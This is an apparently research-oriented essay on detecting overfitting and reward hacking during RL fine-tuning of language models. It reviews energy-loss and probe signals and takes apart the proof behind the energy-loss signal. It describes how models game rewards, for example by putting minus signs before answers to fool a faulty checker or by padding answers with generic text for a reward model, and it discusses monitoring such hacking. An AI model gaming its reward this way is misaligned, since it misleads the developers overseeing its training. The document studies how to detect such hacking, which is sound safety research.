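# Does the final-layer representation of a language model reveal overfitting during reinforcement learning fine-tuning?

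## How reinforcement learning fine-tuning overfits, and what the last layer holds

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning comes late in a language model's training. The model writes answers to a set of prompts, a scorer rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score only approximates what the developers want, so it can keep rising after the answers have stopped improving, or while they get worse. Some researchers therefore look in the activations of the model's last layer for a warning that would appear before the problem is obvious in the answers. Whether such a warning can work depends on which of three different failures "overfitting" refers to, and on what the last layer holds.

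### The training loop

Training starts from the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model, a language model that has already learned to answer questions by imitating examples. Reinforcement learning changes one copy, called the policy model, while another stays frozen for comparison. At each step, the policy model samples answers to a batch of prompts, and the scorer gives each answer a number, the reward. The algorithm then raises the probability of the tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) in answers that did better than expected and lowers it in answers that did worse. The updated policy model answers the next batch of prompts. The reward usually applies to the whole answer (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*), so it does not show which sentence earned it.

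Left alone, this loop can carry the policy model far from the fluent, broadly competent SFT model. Most recipes that use human preferences therefore subtract a penalty for drift:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, r the reward, π the policy model, π_ref the SFT model, and β the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the log-probability of an answer under the policy model minus its log-probability under the SFT model, averaged over answers that the policy model writes. It is zero when the two models agree, and large when the policy model often writes answers that have low probability under the SFT model. Measuring it takes one extra pass of the SFT model over answers already generated. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent recipes leave out the penalty.

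Most of the experiments use one of two algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a second network to predict the reward. It raises or lowers each token's probability according to how far the result was above or below the prediction, and stops once that probability has changed by more than a set fraction. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without the second network. It samples a group of answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in eight passes, its weight in the update is about +2.6, and the seven failures get about −0.4 each. A wrong answer that a faulty checker accepts gets the same weight as a correct one, which is part of why a rare exploit can spread quickly.

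In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from a program that checks the answer. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name RLVR, kept the RLHF objective, including its penalty, but replaced the reward model with a function that returns 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. In both methods, the training score is a proxy reward. The gold reward, which measures what the developers really want, is not used in training. The two can differ even in RLVR. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a program that checks only final answers gives the same reward to a careful derivation and a lucky guess.

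### Three failures under one name

**Exploiting a reward model's errors.** *DeepSeek-R1*, the 2025 report on the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning model, describes reward hacking in a large training effort, where high scores from a reward model for helpfulness went together with worse performance on tasks that need complex reasoning. According to Lambert, typical exploits are long, confident answers that help no more than short ones, or rare tokens that happen to raise the score when repeated.

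Fresh human comparisons of early and late answers would expose overfitting to the reward model, as would benchmarks that don't use that model. New prompts scored by the same reward model would not, because the scores would carry the same errors. A partial check is to split the preference data, train a reward model on each half, and optimise against one while using the other only for evaluation. In an experiment from 2022 that Lambert reproduces, gains on the reward model used for training stopped carrying over to the other after about 150,000 training samples. This check still misses any bias that both halves of the data share.

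**Exploiting a flaw in a checking program.** Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, deliberately built a flawed checker for maths problems that accepted either the correct answer or any negative number. The models they trained on it learned to leave the reasoning intact and put a minus sign in front of the final answer. A checker without the flaw exposes this immediately, but someone has to know about the flaw to fix it.

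RL can sharply increase reward hacking. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), GRPO training against a faulty checker raised the checker's acceptance rate on test problems from 69.5% to 99.4%, while true correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five repetitions showed the same pattern, and each took only 320 sampled answers. The SFT model already hacked in 56.2% of its answers, so the experiment shows RL strengthening an existing behaviour rather than producing a new one. A team that tested on held-out problems with the same faulty checker would have seen what looked like near-perfect generalisation.

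A model can overfit its training problems even when the checker is right every time, so that its gains fail to reach new problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter maths model, for 20 passes over one set of competition problems. After the fifth pass, its success on those problems climbed from 68.69% to 77.06%, while success on validation problems stayed at around 72%. By that measure, the extra training was more wasteful than harmful. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) similarly found that ordinary GRPO earned far more training reward than a variant that periodically filtered the weights down to a rank-one component, yet the two differed only marginally on the test set. Testing a model on new problems with the same checker is enough to detect this kind of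 overfitting.

Lambert reserves "overfitting" for this last failure and uses "over-optimisation" where the metric was wrong. "Reward hacking" fits only exploits against a reward model or a checker. The distinction matters for claims about internal signals, because a statistic that changes when a policy model exploits a reward model may not change when the policy model memorises maths problems. In real runs, other damage also occurs alongside these failures. *Tulu 3* trained on verifiable rewards and found that average scores across a broad set of evaluations usually dropped as the KL divergence grew, though in one comparison the run with the largest divergence had the best average.

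### The overoptimisation curve

The standard account of reward model overoptimisation comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward, because human labels were too expensive to collect as often as they wanted. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used those labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policy models against the proxies and scored the results with both the proxy and gold models. As optimisation continued, the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose to a peak and then fell.

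With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, their fit for the gold reward under reinforcement learning is

R(d) = d (α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the proxy, for instance on its size. (The formula probably fails very close to d = 0, as they note.) Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the whole gain is gone at e times that distance, about 2.7 times. Without a penalty the KL divergence in their runs grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in line with the steps. Put together, a run whose gold reward peaks at step 1,000 would still have about 89% of its gain at step 1,500, about 61% at step 2,000, and nothing at around step 2,700. This is an extrapolation from a fitted curve and not a measurement, but it gives a sense of how late an alarm may come and still be useful. The fast growth in *Verifier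 Errors in RLVR* suggests that a hole in a checker may leave much less room.

In Gao and colleagues' runs, the KL penalty acted like early stopping. It did not increase the gold reward reached at a given KL divergence, though they thought this result might be sensitive to their settings. A team might therefore simply stop at a fixed divergence, but it would need to know which one. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of preference comparisons behind the proxy and K is the KL budget. This implies that the budget should grow with the logarithm of the data, so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of KL (in natural logarithms). Their fits have R² between 97% and 99%, but they come from picking the best of many samples and from reweighting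 the model's answers, not from PPO or GRPO. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-many selection for the same progress, so a stopping point from one method does not apply to the other.

Not every imperfect proxy produces a peak in the gold reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy equal to the gold reward plus a constant ranks all answers correctly, so optimising it does no harm. The harm depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the behaviour that training amplifies, which the reward curve does not show. Human raters could detect this, but they are slow and expensive. A team without a gold reward or the budget for constant human rating would want a measure it can take from the training run itself.

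### From the last hidden state to the next token

A transformer, the kind of network behind these models, is a stack of blocks. Each token in the text has a hidden state, a vector of typically a few thousand numbers, and each block adds something to it. Take a policy model in the middle of a maths answer that has just written "the total number of ways is". The next token follows from the hidden state of the word "is" in a few operations:

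1. The last block takes in that hidden state, adds information drawn from earlier tokens (attention), then adds the output of a small feed-forward network. Call the resulting vector h.
2. The final normalisation rescales h. Many current open models divide it by the root mean square of its entries and multiply each entry by a learned weight. Call the result n.
3. The output matrix has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The score of a token is the dot product of its row with n.
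4. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the sampler draws the next token.

Nothing else lies between h and the choice of word. If training against the faulty maths checker makes a minus sign likely at this point, the dot product of n with the row for "−" must have risen relative to its dot products with the rows for the digits. Training can change the rows too, but each row is the same in every context, so a minus sign that appears only before final answers must come mainly from a change in n. In the plain form of the update, the gradient with respect to the scores is the answer's weight times the difference between the one-hot vector for the token the model wrote and the probabilities it gave. This gradient passes back through h before it reaches any earlier block.

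This justifies examining the last layer, but it is only a weak reason to expect a clear sign of overfitting there, because real improvement in mathematics changes h too. The KL divergence, which most teams log, already captures part of what h could reveal, since it is computed from the probabilities in step 4, only a few operations after h. Normalisation also complicates measuring the size of h. Doubling every entry of h leaves n unchanged (up to a tiny constant that prevents division by zero), so the next-token probabilities depend on the direction of h and not directly on its length.

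Researchers have nonetheless tried to detect overfitting from hidden states in three ways. The first tracks their length through energy loss, which is the drop in the sum of absolute activations across a layer. The second measures effective rank, roughly the number of directions that a set of hidden states uses. The third trains probes, which are small classifiers, to tell "hack" from "honest" in the hidden states.

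### What an early warning must do

An early warning has to rise before hacking is frequent. *SimHack* (2026) defines H_t as the share of sampled answers at training step t that hack, and the onset of frequent hacking as the first step at which H_t reaches a chosen level, such as 50%. The lead time is the number of steps between the alarm and that onset. Any published lead time therefore depends on the chosen level. An alarm that goes off when 20% of answers already hack has a positive lead time if the level is 50% but none if it is 10%.

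"Early" has a second meaning in this literature. The detector in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) is early because it works before an answer is complete. This helps to block that answer but does not by itself show when to stop a training run. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) makes the kind of claim that matters for training, that a probe score forecasts the onset and severity of hacking while the visible rate of hacking is still low.

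The signal must also stay low in healthy runs, because almost any statistic that drifts during training will correlate with hacking in a study that contains only hacking runs. Wang, Joshi and colleagues compared a model whose prompts leaked the answer, disguised as a problem number, with a model trained on the same task without the leak. The KL measure and the length of the written reasoning changed in similar ways in both, so neither distinguished the two runs. A last-layer statistic needs the same comparison with a clean run of similar length, probably repeated for each new training recipe, since *SimHack* finds that reward hacking is sensitive to several components of the training set-up.

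Finally, an internal signal is useful only if it adds something to simpler measurements: the reward curve, the KL divergence, answer length, and a person reading samples. Reading samples can catch even uncommon hacks. If 5% of answers contain a hack that a reader can recognise, a random sample of 100 answers has a more than 99% chance of including at least one. An internal signal would be most useful when readers cannot recognise the hack, or when it is still too rare for a sample to catch. It would add little for a model that has merely overfitted its training problems, because running the existing checker on answers to a few hundred new problems tests for that directly.

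## Measuring the change in activation size across the last layer

Tracking the size of the hidden states probably needs the fewest resources of the three approaches, because it takes only two sums per token and no labelled examples or second network. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* that hidden states lose more and more of their size in the policy model's last layer as PPO training goes on, and that the losses are largest for answers that hack the reward model. Nearly all the evidence for this signal comes from that one paper, so the signal's value depends on exactly what they measured and how they decided which answers were hacks.

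### Computing energy loss

The L1 norm of a vector is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Miao and colleagues call this the energy of a hidden state, and define the energy loss of a layer as

ΔE = ‖h_in‖₁ − ‖h_out‖₁

where h_in is the hidden state that enters the layer and h_out the one that leaves it. The energy loss of a whole answer is the average over its tokens. Following it through a training run takes three steps:

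1. Before training, the SFT model answers a fixed set of prompts. For each token of each answer, the team takes the vectors entering and leaving the last layer, computes both L1 norms and subtracts the second from the first. It averages these differences over the answer and stores the result.
2. At regular intervals during training, the policy model answers the same prompts and the team repeats the calculation.
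3. For each prompt, the team subtracts the stored SFT value from the new one.

Take a hidden state with only four entries, (3, −2, 1, −4), which has an L1 norm of 10. Suppose the SFT model's last layer turns it into a vector with a norm of 7. The energy loss is 3. After some reinforcement learning, the last layer turns the same input into a vector with a norm of 4.5, and the energy loss is now 5.5, a rise of 2.5. (Energy loss can also be negative, because each block adds something to the hidden state and the result is often larger than the input. Going from −3 to −0.5 would be the same rise of 2.5.)

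In a real run the input changes, because training also alters the earlier blocks and the policy model writes different words from the SFT model. The comparison in step 3 therefore mixes a change in the network with a change in the text. Repetitive or formulaic text might have a high energy loss in any model, including the SFT model. Measuring the SFT model's energy loss on the policy model's answers would separate these effects. If the SFT model scores 3 on its own answers and 4.5 on the policy model's, and the policy model scores 5.5 on its own, then 1.5 of the 2.5 increase comes from the text. Teams that log the KL divergence already run the SFT model over those answers, so this measurement takes little extra compute. Miao and colleagues do not report this split.

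Rounding can also distort the measurement. Many training runs store activations in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps about two or three significant digits. Between 4,096 and 8,192 it can represent only multiples of 32, so an L1 norm in that range could be off by up to 16, which may be as large as the change being measured. Converting the entries to 32-bit numbers before adding them up avoids this. The average should also leave out padding and the prompt, particularly the first token, whose activations are often far larger than the rest.

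### What happened in the PPO runs

Miao and colleagues trained four models, Llama3-8B, Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, on two tasks. For dialogue, they fine-tuned on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and trained the reward model on Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness data. For summarisation, they used Reddit posts throughout. They ran PPO for one pass over the prompts, with answers of at most 512 tokens. Energy loss in the last layer rose gradually for every model on both tasks.

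Miao and colleagues then compared individual answers from before and after PPO. The test prompts came from AlpacaFarm (a set of general instructions not used in training), the helpful and harmless halves of the Anthropic data, and Reddit. They sorted the PPO model's answers into normal ones and hacks, and plotted the distribution of energy loss in each group. They report that, for all four models on all four test sets, PPO answers generally had higher energy loss than SFT answers, and hacks had higher energy loss than normal PPO answers. The gap between hacks and normal answers is a stronger result than the rising curves, because both groups come from the same trained model, so a general rise in energy loss across that model's answers would not explain it.

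Miao and colleagues compared every layer before and after RLHF, on three of the models and the two Anthropic test sets. The last layer gave the most pronounced and stable pattern, which supports the choice to measure the change there. Earlier layers sometimes moved in the same direction, but less consistently across models and datasets. Miao and colleagues suggest that the last layer holds richer semantic information because it is closest to the output, but their experiment did not test this explanation. The comparison did not include Mistral-7B or the summarisation task.

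They also found that most of the increase came from a fall in the output norm rather than a rise in the input norm, though they mention this only in a remark and give no percentages. A team could therefore log ‖h_out‖₁ alone and capture most of the signal, but any doubt about how to measure the output vector is also a doubt about the main result.

Their explanation for the link with hacking is that a policy model which overfits to the reward model's tastes pays less attention to the prompt. (They also offer a mathematical argument, which needs separate treatment.) To test this, they used a measure called contextual dependency strength:

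(PPL(y) − PPL(y | x)) / PPL(y)

PPL is perplexity, which is high when a model predicts a text poorly. PPL(y) is the perplexity of the answer on its own, and PPL(y | x) is its perplexity given the prompt. An answer with a perplexity of 20 alone and 8 with the prompt scores 0.6, because the prompt makes much of it predictable. A stock refusal might have a perplexity of 5 alone and 4.5 with the prompt, which would score 0.1. In the three models tested, answers with excessive energy loss tended to have low contextual dependency.

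This fits the paper's examples of hacking. In one, the model answers a question about why serial killers escaped arrest in the 1970s with long advice about mental health and crisis hotlines. In another, it answers a question about soil for cacti and then adds instructions for moving a succulent outdoors. But a short, correct refusal of a dangerous request could also have low contextual dependency without being hacking, because the same refusal would fit thousands of other prompts. The correlation supports a narrower reading, in which energy loss responds to generic text, which these reward models happened to over-reward.

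### How they identified the hacks

GPT-4 labeled the dialogue answers, with instructions to count an answer as a hack if it contained a large amount of irrelevant content, refused a harmless request out of excessive caution, or extensively repeated one idea. Two expert annotators checked 200 AlpacaFarm cases and agreed with GPT-4 on 97.5% of them.

The summarisation labels are more of a problem. GPT-4 could not reliably identify hacked summaries when given simple instructions, so Miao and colleagues used InfoRM, a reward model developed by an overlapping group of researchers. InfoRM identifies hacks as outliers in its internal representation. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), a later paper on the same detector, interprets these outliers as deviations from the distribution of SFT answers. Energy loss is also measured against the SFT model, so the summarisation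 result partly shows that two measures of distance from that model agree. They might agree because both detect hacking, or because both are affected by something simpler, such as summaries becoming much longer.

Human checks reduce this worry but don't remove it. The annotators agreed with InfoRM on 95% of 200 summaries, but this is hard to judge because Miao and colleagues do not report how many of the 200 were hacks. If only 10 were, a labeller that called every summary normal would also have reached 95%. The 97.5% agreement for dialogue has the same problem. Separate figures for hacks missed and normal answers wrongly flagged would have shown how well InfoRM distinguishes the two.

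The dialogue evidence deserves more weight because GPT-4 judged the text of the answers without access to activations. However, its labels cover only hacks that a reader can recognise from a short description. We cannot tell from them whether energy loss would reveal hacks that GPT-4 missed, where an internal signal would be most useful.

### Does energy loss rise before quality falls?

Miao and colleagues plot energy loss over the course of training, along with how often GPT-4 prefers the policy model's answers to the SFT model's, counting a tie as half a win. Under plain PPO, this win rate fell significantly in the later stages. The curves could in principle show whether energy loss gives advance notice of that decline, but Miao and colleagues do not make the comparison. They also do not report the step at which the win rate peaked or the step at which energy loss became abnormal, so they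 give no lead time.

The paper defines the energy loss phenomenon in two parts: energy loss increases gradually during reinforcement learning, and an *excessive* increase indicates reward hacking. A gradual increase is therefore not itself a warning. If energy loss rises gradually from the beginning, it also rises while the answers are still improving, so stopping at any increase would end almost every run too early. A usable warning needs a threshold for "excessive", and the paper doesn't give one. It also doesn't report an AUROC for separating hacks from normal answers, or a false-alarm rate.

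The comparison of individual answers cannot settle the timing either, because it uses models from after PPO training, when hacks were already common enough to plot. On dialogue, those models had probably gone well past the peak. Miao and colleagues compared their modified PPO with plain PPO and the SFT model, using Llama3-8B. On all three dialogue test sets, the modified version won more often against plain PPO (68% to 78% of comparisons) than against the SFT model (62% to 72%), which suggests that plain PPO had left the model worse than it was before reinforcement learning. Hacks from such a model are likely to be blatant, and a statistic that separates them from normal answers might do much less well on the milder hacks that appear early in a run.

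The claim about timing is nevertheless stronger in the slides for the conference talk than in the paper. In the paper, an excessive rise "indicates reward hacking", whereas Miao (2025) writes in the slides that it indicates "the onset of reward hacking". The slides present the same two observations as the paper and no new evidence about onset.

Miao and colleagues also don't show energy loss for a healthy run. Their training curves for energy loss cover plain PPO, which ended in hacking, and a modified version, which penalises changes in energy loss. The modified version can't serve as a healthy control because the penalty itself limits the signal. They also trained models with an ordinary KL penalty, which they report mitigated hacking effectively, though with smaller gains in quality. For those runs they plot the win rate but not the energy loss. If energy loss stayed low in them, the case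 for the signal would be much stronger, but if it rose just as much as in plain PPO, the signal would mostly reflect the amount of training.

### Before or after the final normalisation

The meaning of a falling output norm depends on whether h_out is the raw output of the last block or the same vector after the final normalisation, since the two can behave quite differently.

As the previous section explained, the final normalisation cancels any uniform scaling of the raw output vector, so shrinking that vector does not affect what the model writes, except through the tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This constant is 10⁻⁶ by default in *modeling llama kv*, a public copy of the code for Llama models.

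Training does not push directly on the vector's raw length. Because the scores do not depend on that length, the gradient through the normalisation step is at right angles to the vector (ignoring the tiny constant added for numerical stability). If the length falls during reinforcement learning, this is a side effect of weight changes that raised the reward in some other way. The fall can still be a useful sign of overfitting, but there is less reason to expect it in a different model or under a different training recipe.

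After normalisation, leaving aside the learned weights, every vector has the same L2 norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The L1 norm then depends only on how evenly the activation is spread over the entries. For example, (1, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 0, 0) both have an L2 norm of 2, but their L1 norms are 4 and 2. A fall in the L1 norm after normalisation therefore means that activation has concentrated in fewer entries or, when the learned weights are included, has moved to entries with smaller weights. Unlike uniform shrinkage, either change can affect the next token.

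The earlier toy case can illustrate both. The input has a norm of 10 as before, and the learned weights are all 1.

| Output of the last block | L1 norm before normalisation | Energy loss | L1 norm after normalisation | Next-token scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model: (2, −2, 1, −2) | 7 | 3 | 3.88 | starting point |
| Shrunk: (1.29, −1.29, 0.64, −1.29) | 4.5 | 5.5 | 3.88 | same |
| Concentrated: (4, −0.5, 0, 0) | 4.5 | 5.5 | 2.23 | different |

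Energy loss rises by 2.5 in both trained cases, but in the first the model's behaviour at this token is unchanged.

Miao and colleagues' definition refers to the input and output hidden states of a layer, and in one of their theorems they explain "layer" as a transformer block. This suggests that the vector they used was the block's raw output. In EasyDeL, for instance, a library that reimplements Llama, a block returns its input plus what it has added, without normalising the sum. But the appendix on their training set-up doesn't specify where they read the vector. The code they promised to release would be the best place to check.

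Common software makes it easy to pick up the wrong vector. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes the field `last_hidden_state` as the output of the model's last layer, but some models in that library normalise the last hidden state before returning it, and its Llama models normally do. The last item in the list of hidden states is then the normalised vector, while the item before it is the raw input to the last block. Subtracting the norm of one from the norm of the other mixes two scales. In the toy case, this would give 10 − 3.88 = 6.12 for both the SFT model and the shrunk vector, so the calculation would miss the shrinkage. Other libraries make the choice explicit. Modular's *ReturnHiddenStates*, for example, has separate options for hidden states and for hidden states after the final norm.

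The safest approach is to attach a hook (a function that runs whenever a given part of the network does) to the last block and record the block's input and output directly. Applying the model's final normalisation to the recorded output should reproduce the vector passed to the output matrix. If it doesn't, the hook is in the wrong place.

The scale of the published numbers is also unclear. In their modified PPO, Miao and colleagues multiply the change in energy loss by a coefficient and subtract the result from the reward. For Llama3-8B, a coefficient of 35 worked best on dialogue and 25 on summarisation. That model's hidden states have 4,096 entries. If the entries averaged about 1 in absolute value, the L1 norm would be roughly 4,000, a 1% change would be 40, and multiplying by 35 would give a penalty of 1,400. Reward-model scores usually differ by only a few points, so the penalty would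 far outweigh those differences. Miao and colleagues may therefore have divided the norm by the number of entries, or rescaled it in some other way that they do not describe. A cut-off taken from their plots is therefore not safe to reuse in another implementation.

A team trying the signal can avoid much of the ambiguity by logging the raw L1 norm, the raw L2 norm and the ratio of the first to the second. The ratio measures how widely a vector's magnitude is spread across its entries, regardless of scale. In the toy case it is 1.94 for both the SFT vector and the shrunk one, and 1.12 for the concentrated one. A fall in the ratio on the same text shows that the vector's direction has changed, though useful learning changes it as well. A steady ratio does not prove that the direction is unchanged, because reordering a vector's entries or flipping some of their signs leaves the ratio the same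 but usually changes the next-token scores. To confirm that a fall in the L2 norm is only shrinkage, the team can run both models on the same text and compute the cosine similarity of their last-block outputs, which is 1 only when the two vectors point in the same direction.

### The survey's recommendation and the missing replications

In their 2026 survey of reward hacking, Wang, Tian and colleagues call energy loss "a reliable, lightweight signal" and say it is uniquely suited to continuous monitoring during reinforcement learning.

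"Lightweight" is a fair description, because the calculation sums over the entries of two vectors of a few thousand numbers per token, while a 7-billion-parameter model performs billions of operations for the same token. The main difficulty is engineering, because fast generation software often does not return hidden states. A team would usually take them from the later pass in which the training code recomputes the probabilities of the sampled tokens.

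The survey's word "reliable" goes beyond the evidence, because the survey cites only Miao and colleagues for it, and they gave no error rates. The survey also says the norm drops precipitously when reward hacking occurs. Miao and colleagues do write of a "significant decline" in the output norm, but their training curves show energy loss rising gradually. This matters for an alarm because a slow drift is harder to detect than a sudden drop without a carefully chosen threshold. Wang, Tian and colleagues are more careful in the survey's table of methods, where they limit the signal's scope to "contextual evasion", meaning answers that ignore the input.

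That limit would exclude many of the hacks that occur with verifiable rewards. For example, a model that reasons correctly about a maths problem and then puts a minus sign in front of the answer to fool a faulty checker has not ignored the prompt. Averaging over tokens makes such hacks even harder to detect. If energy loss rose by 5 at the minus sign and nowhere else in a 400-token answer, the average would rise by only 0.0125. Storing the value for each token, or at least storing the final answer's value separately from the reasoning's, would keep such a change visible, but it is unknown whether the change would occur. The experiments with energy loss also did not address memorisation of training problems, which is a different failure.

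No independent group appears to have repeated the measurement, whether with PPO or GRPO, with verifiable rewards, or on models newer than Llama 3, although a small replication could easily have gone unnoticed. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) identifies excessive variation in hidden-state norms as the main source of over-optimisation. However, the norms were measured in reward models, so the result does not show that a policy model's norms reveal anything. Beigi and colleagues found signals in the policy model's activations well before sustained hacking, but they decoded particular directions in the hidden states rather than measuring overall size.

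The closest template for the missing experiment is a test by Wang, Joshi and colleagues of a score for how little of its reasoning a model needs to obtain the reward. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO in one run with a loophole and another without. The score rose sharply, along with the reward, once the first model began to exploit the loophole, and it drifted downwards in the second run. Energy loss could be tested in the same way, and anyone repeating the two runs would only need to log the norms as well. If it rose in both runs, it would be of little use as a warning sign in that training setup.

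## Whether the mathematical argument for the norm signal holds

Since nobody appears to have replicated the energy loss results, a proof would be the best reason to expect the signal to work on a new model. Miao and colleagues try to prove that energy loss limits how much an answer can depend on its prompt, so that a rise in energy loss pushes the policy model towards less relevant answers. The proof fails because its main formula depends on how much energy loss varies between prompts, not on how high it is, and several steps fail in simple cases. There seems to be no published critique of the proof and no reply from Miao and colleagues to these points, so the objections here rest only on the algebra, which a reader can check by hand.

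### What Theorem 3 claims

Mutual information, written I(X;Y), measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a user sends one of two equally likely prompts. If the model answers each with a different sentence, we can tell from the answer which prompt the user sent, and the mutual information is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the model answers both with the same sentence, the mutual information is zero, its lowest possible value.

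With X for the prompt and Y for the answer, Theorem 3 is

I(X;Y) ≤ E[(ΔE + α)²] / (2σ²) + log √(2πσ²)

where ΔE is the energy loss of a layer, E[ ] is an average over prompts, and σ is a positive constant. The remaining term, α, is the average L1 norm of the hidden states leaving the layer minus the average L1 norm of those entering it. Miao and colleagues call it the global energy offset.

They read the formula as an upper bound on relevance that falls as energy loss rises. Corollary 4 restricts this reading to energy losses below −α. Above that threshold, the bound rises with energy loss, and they concede that the effect on relevance there "remains an open question".

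### The average energy loss cancels

Energy loss is the input norm minus the output norm, and α is the average output norm minus the average input norm. So α is simply minus the average energy loss, and the expected square in the theorem is

E[(ΔE − average ΔE)²]

which is the variance of energy loss. Adding 10 to the energy loss of every prompt changes nothing, because α falls by 10 at the same time.

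The table shows this for a model with two equally likely prompts. The last column uses the σ that minimizes the bound, where σ² equals the variance V and the bound is ½ log(2πeV).

| Energy loss on the two prompts | Average | Variance | Lowest bound (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 3 | 1 | 1.42 |
| 12 and 14 | 13 | 1 | 1.42 |
| 11 and 15 | 13 | 4 | 2.11 |
| 2.9 and 3.1 | 3 | 0.01 | −0.88 |

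If losses of 2 and 4 become 12 and 14, energy loss rises a lot, but the bound stays the same because the spread hasn't changed. If they become 11 and 15 instead, the spread widens and the bound rises. A real PPO run may look more like the second case, because hacks have a higher energy loss than normal answers from the same model, and a mixture of the two would tend to widen the spread. The theorem would then allow more relevance as hacking becomes more common.

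Keeping α fixed at its value for the SFT model during training makes things worse. With α fixed at −3, losses of 12 and 14 give squares of 81 and 121, which average 101 instead of 1. Any rise in the average loss above the SFT model's value now increases the bound, which is the opposite of what Miao and colleagues want.

The threshold in Corollary 4 has the same problem, since −α is the average energy loss. The corollary therefore covers only prompts with below-average energy loss. Increasing the energy loss of these prompts moves them closer to the average and reduces the variance. Hacks, at least as a group, have above-average energy loss, so the corollary does not cover the answers that matter most.

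In their survey, Wang, Tian and colleagues rely on this theorem when they call energy loss a reliable signal and describe it as an observable upper bound on the collapse of mutual information. Even if the theorem were right, it would bound the mutual information, not its collapse. An upper bound on the collapse would limit how irrelevant the answers could become, which would be reassuring.

### A bound below zero

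The last row of the table refutes the theorem as stated. Suppose the model gives a different answer to each of the two prompts, and its energy losses are 2.9 and 3.1. The mutual information is then 0.69 nats, but the theorem's upper bound is −0.88.

The proof places no condition on σ. If the theorem only needs to hold for some σ, a large enough value makes it true, but energy loss then has almost no effect on the bound. For example, with 1,000 equally likely prompts, mutual information cannot exceed ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, whatever the model writes. Setting σ to 399 makes log √(2πσ²) alone equal to 6.9, so the inequality holds, but a variance of 1 then adds only about 0.000003 nats.

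The bound also depends on how the norm is scaled. Reporting each norm as an average over the 4,096 entries of a Llama3-8B hidden state, rather than as a sum, divides it by 4,096. This lowers the best available bound by ln 4,096, or 8.3 nats, even though the mutual information between prompts and answers stays the same.

### Where the proof goes wrong

The proof starts from the data-processing inequality. If X affects Y only through a chain of intermediate variables, X and Y cannot share more information than any two neighbouring variables in the chain. Miao and colleagues use a chain that runs from the prompt to the hidden states entering the layer, then to those leaving it, then to the answer. This chain holds for a single next token, provided the hidden states include those of all earlier tokens, because attention reads from them. It doesn't hold for a whole answer, because the model feeds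 each sampled token back in, so later hidden states depend on the part of the answer already written.

The proof then requires a finite upper bound on the information shared by the layer's input and output. Because the same input always gives the same output, the proof represents the output's conditional density as a Dirac delta, a spike with infinite height, zero width and a total area of 1. If the output varies continuously, the information it shares with the input is infinite. The proof reaches a finite bound by replacing the delta with 1 inside an integral, as if a density could not exceed 1. Unlike a probability, a density can exceed 1. For example, a number spread evenly between 0 and 0.1 has a density of 10 throughout that range. Treating hidden states as the finite set of vectors that a computer can store would avoid the infinity, but the rest of the proof would then have to use probabilities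 instead of densities.

The bell curve comes next. To approximate the distribution of output vectors, Miao and colleagues choose

q(h) = (1/√(2πσ²)) · exp(−(‖h‖₁ − m)² / (2σ²))

where m is the average output norm. This is a density over one number, the norm, but the proof uses it as a density over whole vectors. Many vectors have the same norm, and q gives each of them the full height of the curve. Its total over all vectors is therefore not 1, as the inequality requires. For vectors with only two entries and an average norm of 7, the total is about 28. For 4,096 entries with an average absolute value of 1, correcting the total would add roughly 6,900 nats to the bound, compared with the 6.9 nats that 1,000 prompts could supply. This error is the main reason why the published bound can drop below zero.

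At this point energy loss has not yet appeared. The bound contains only the variance of the output norm. To bring in energy loss, the proof replaces the average input norm with each prompt's own input norm, and justifies this by Jensen's inequality (the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average). The claim amounts to

variance of output norm ≤ variance of energy loss

If the input and output norms were independent, Jensen's inequality would show that the variance of the energy loss is at least the variance of the output norm, but the norms can be dependent. For example, two prompts could have input norms of 8 and 12 and output norms of 5 and 9. The energy loss is then 3 for both prompts, so its variance is 0, while the variance of the output norm is 4. The inequality fails in the same way whenever the output norm equals a varying input norm plus a constant. When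 the variance of the energy loss is 0, the theorem's right-hand side also has no lower limit, because a smaller σ always makes it lower.

In general, the step requires the covariance of the two norms to be at most half the variance of the input norm. A transformer block adds its result to its input, so I expect the two norms to rise and fall together closely enough to violate this condition in many models. Anyone who has logged both norms can check this with a few lines of code.

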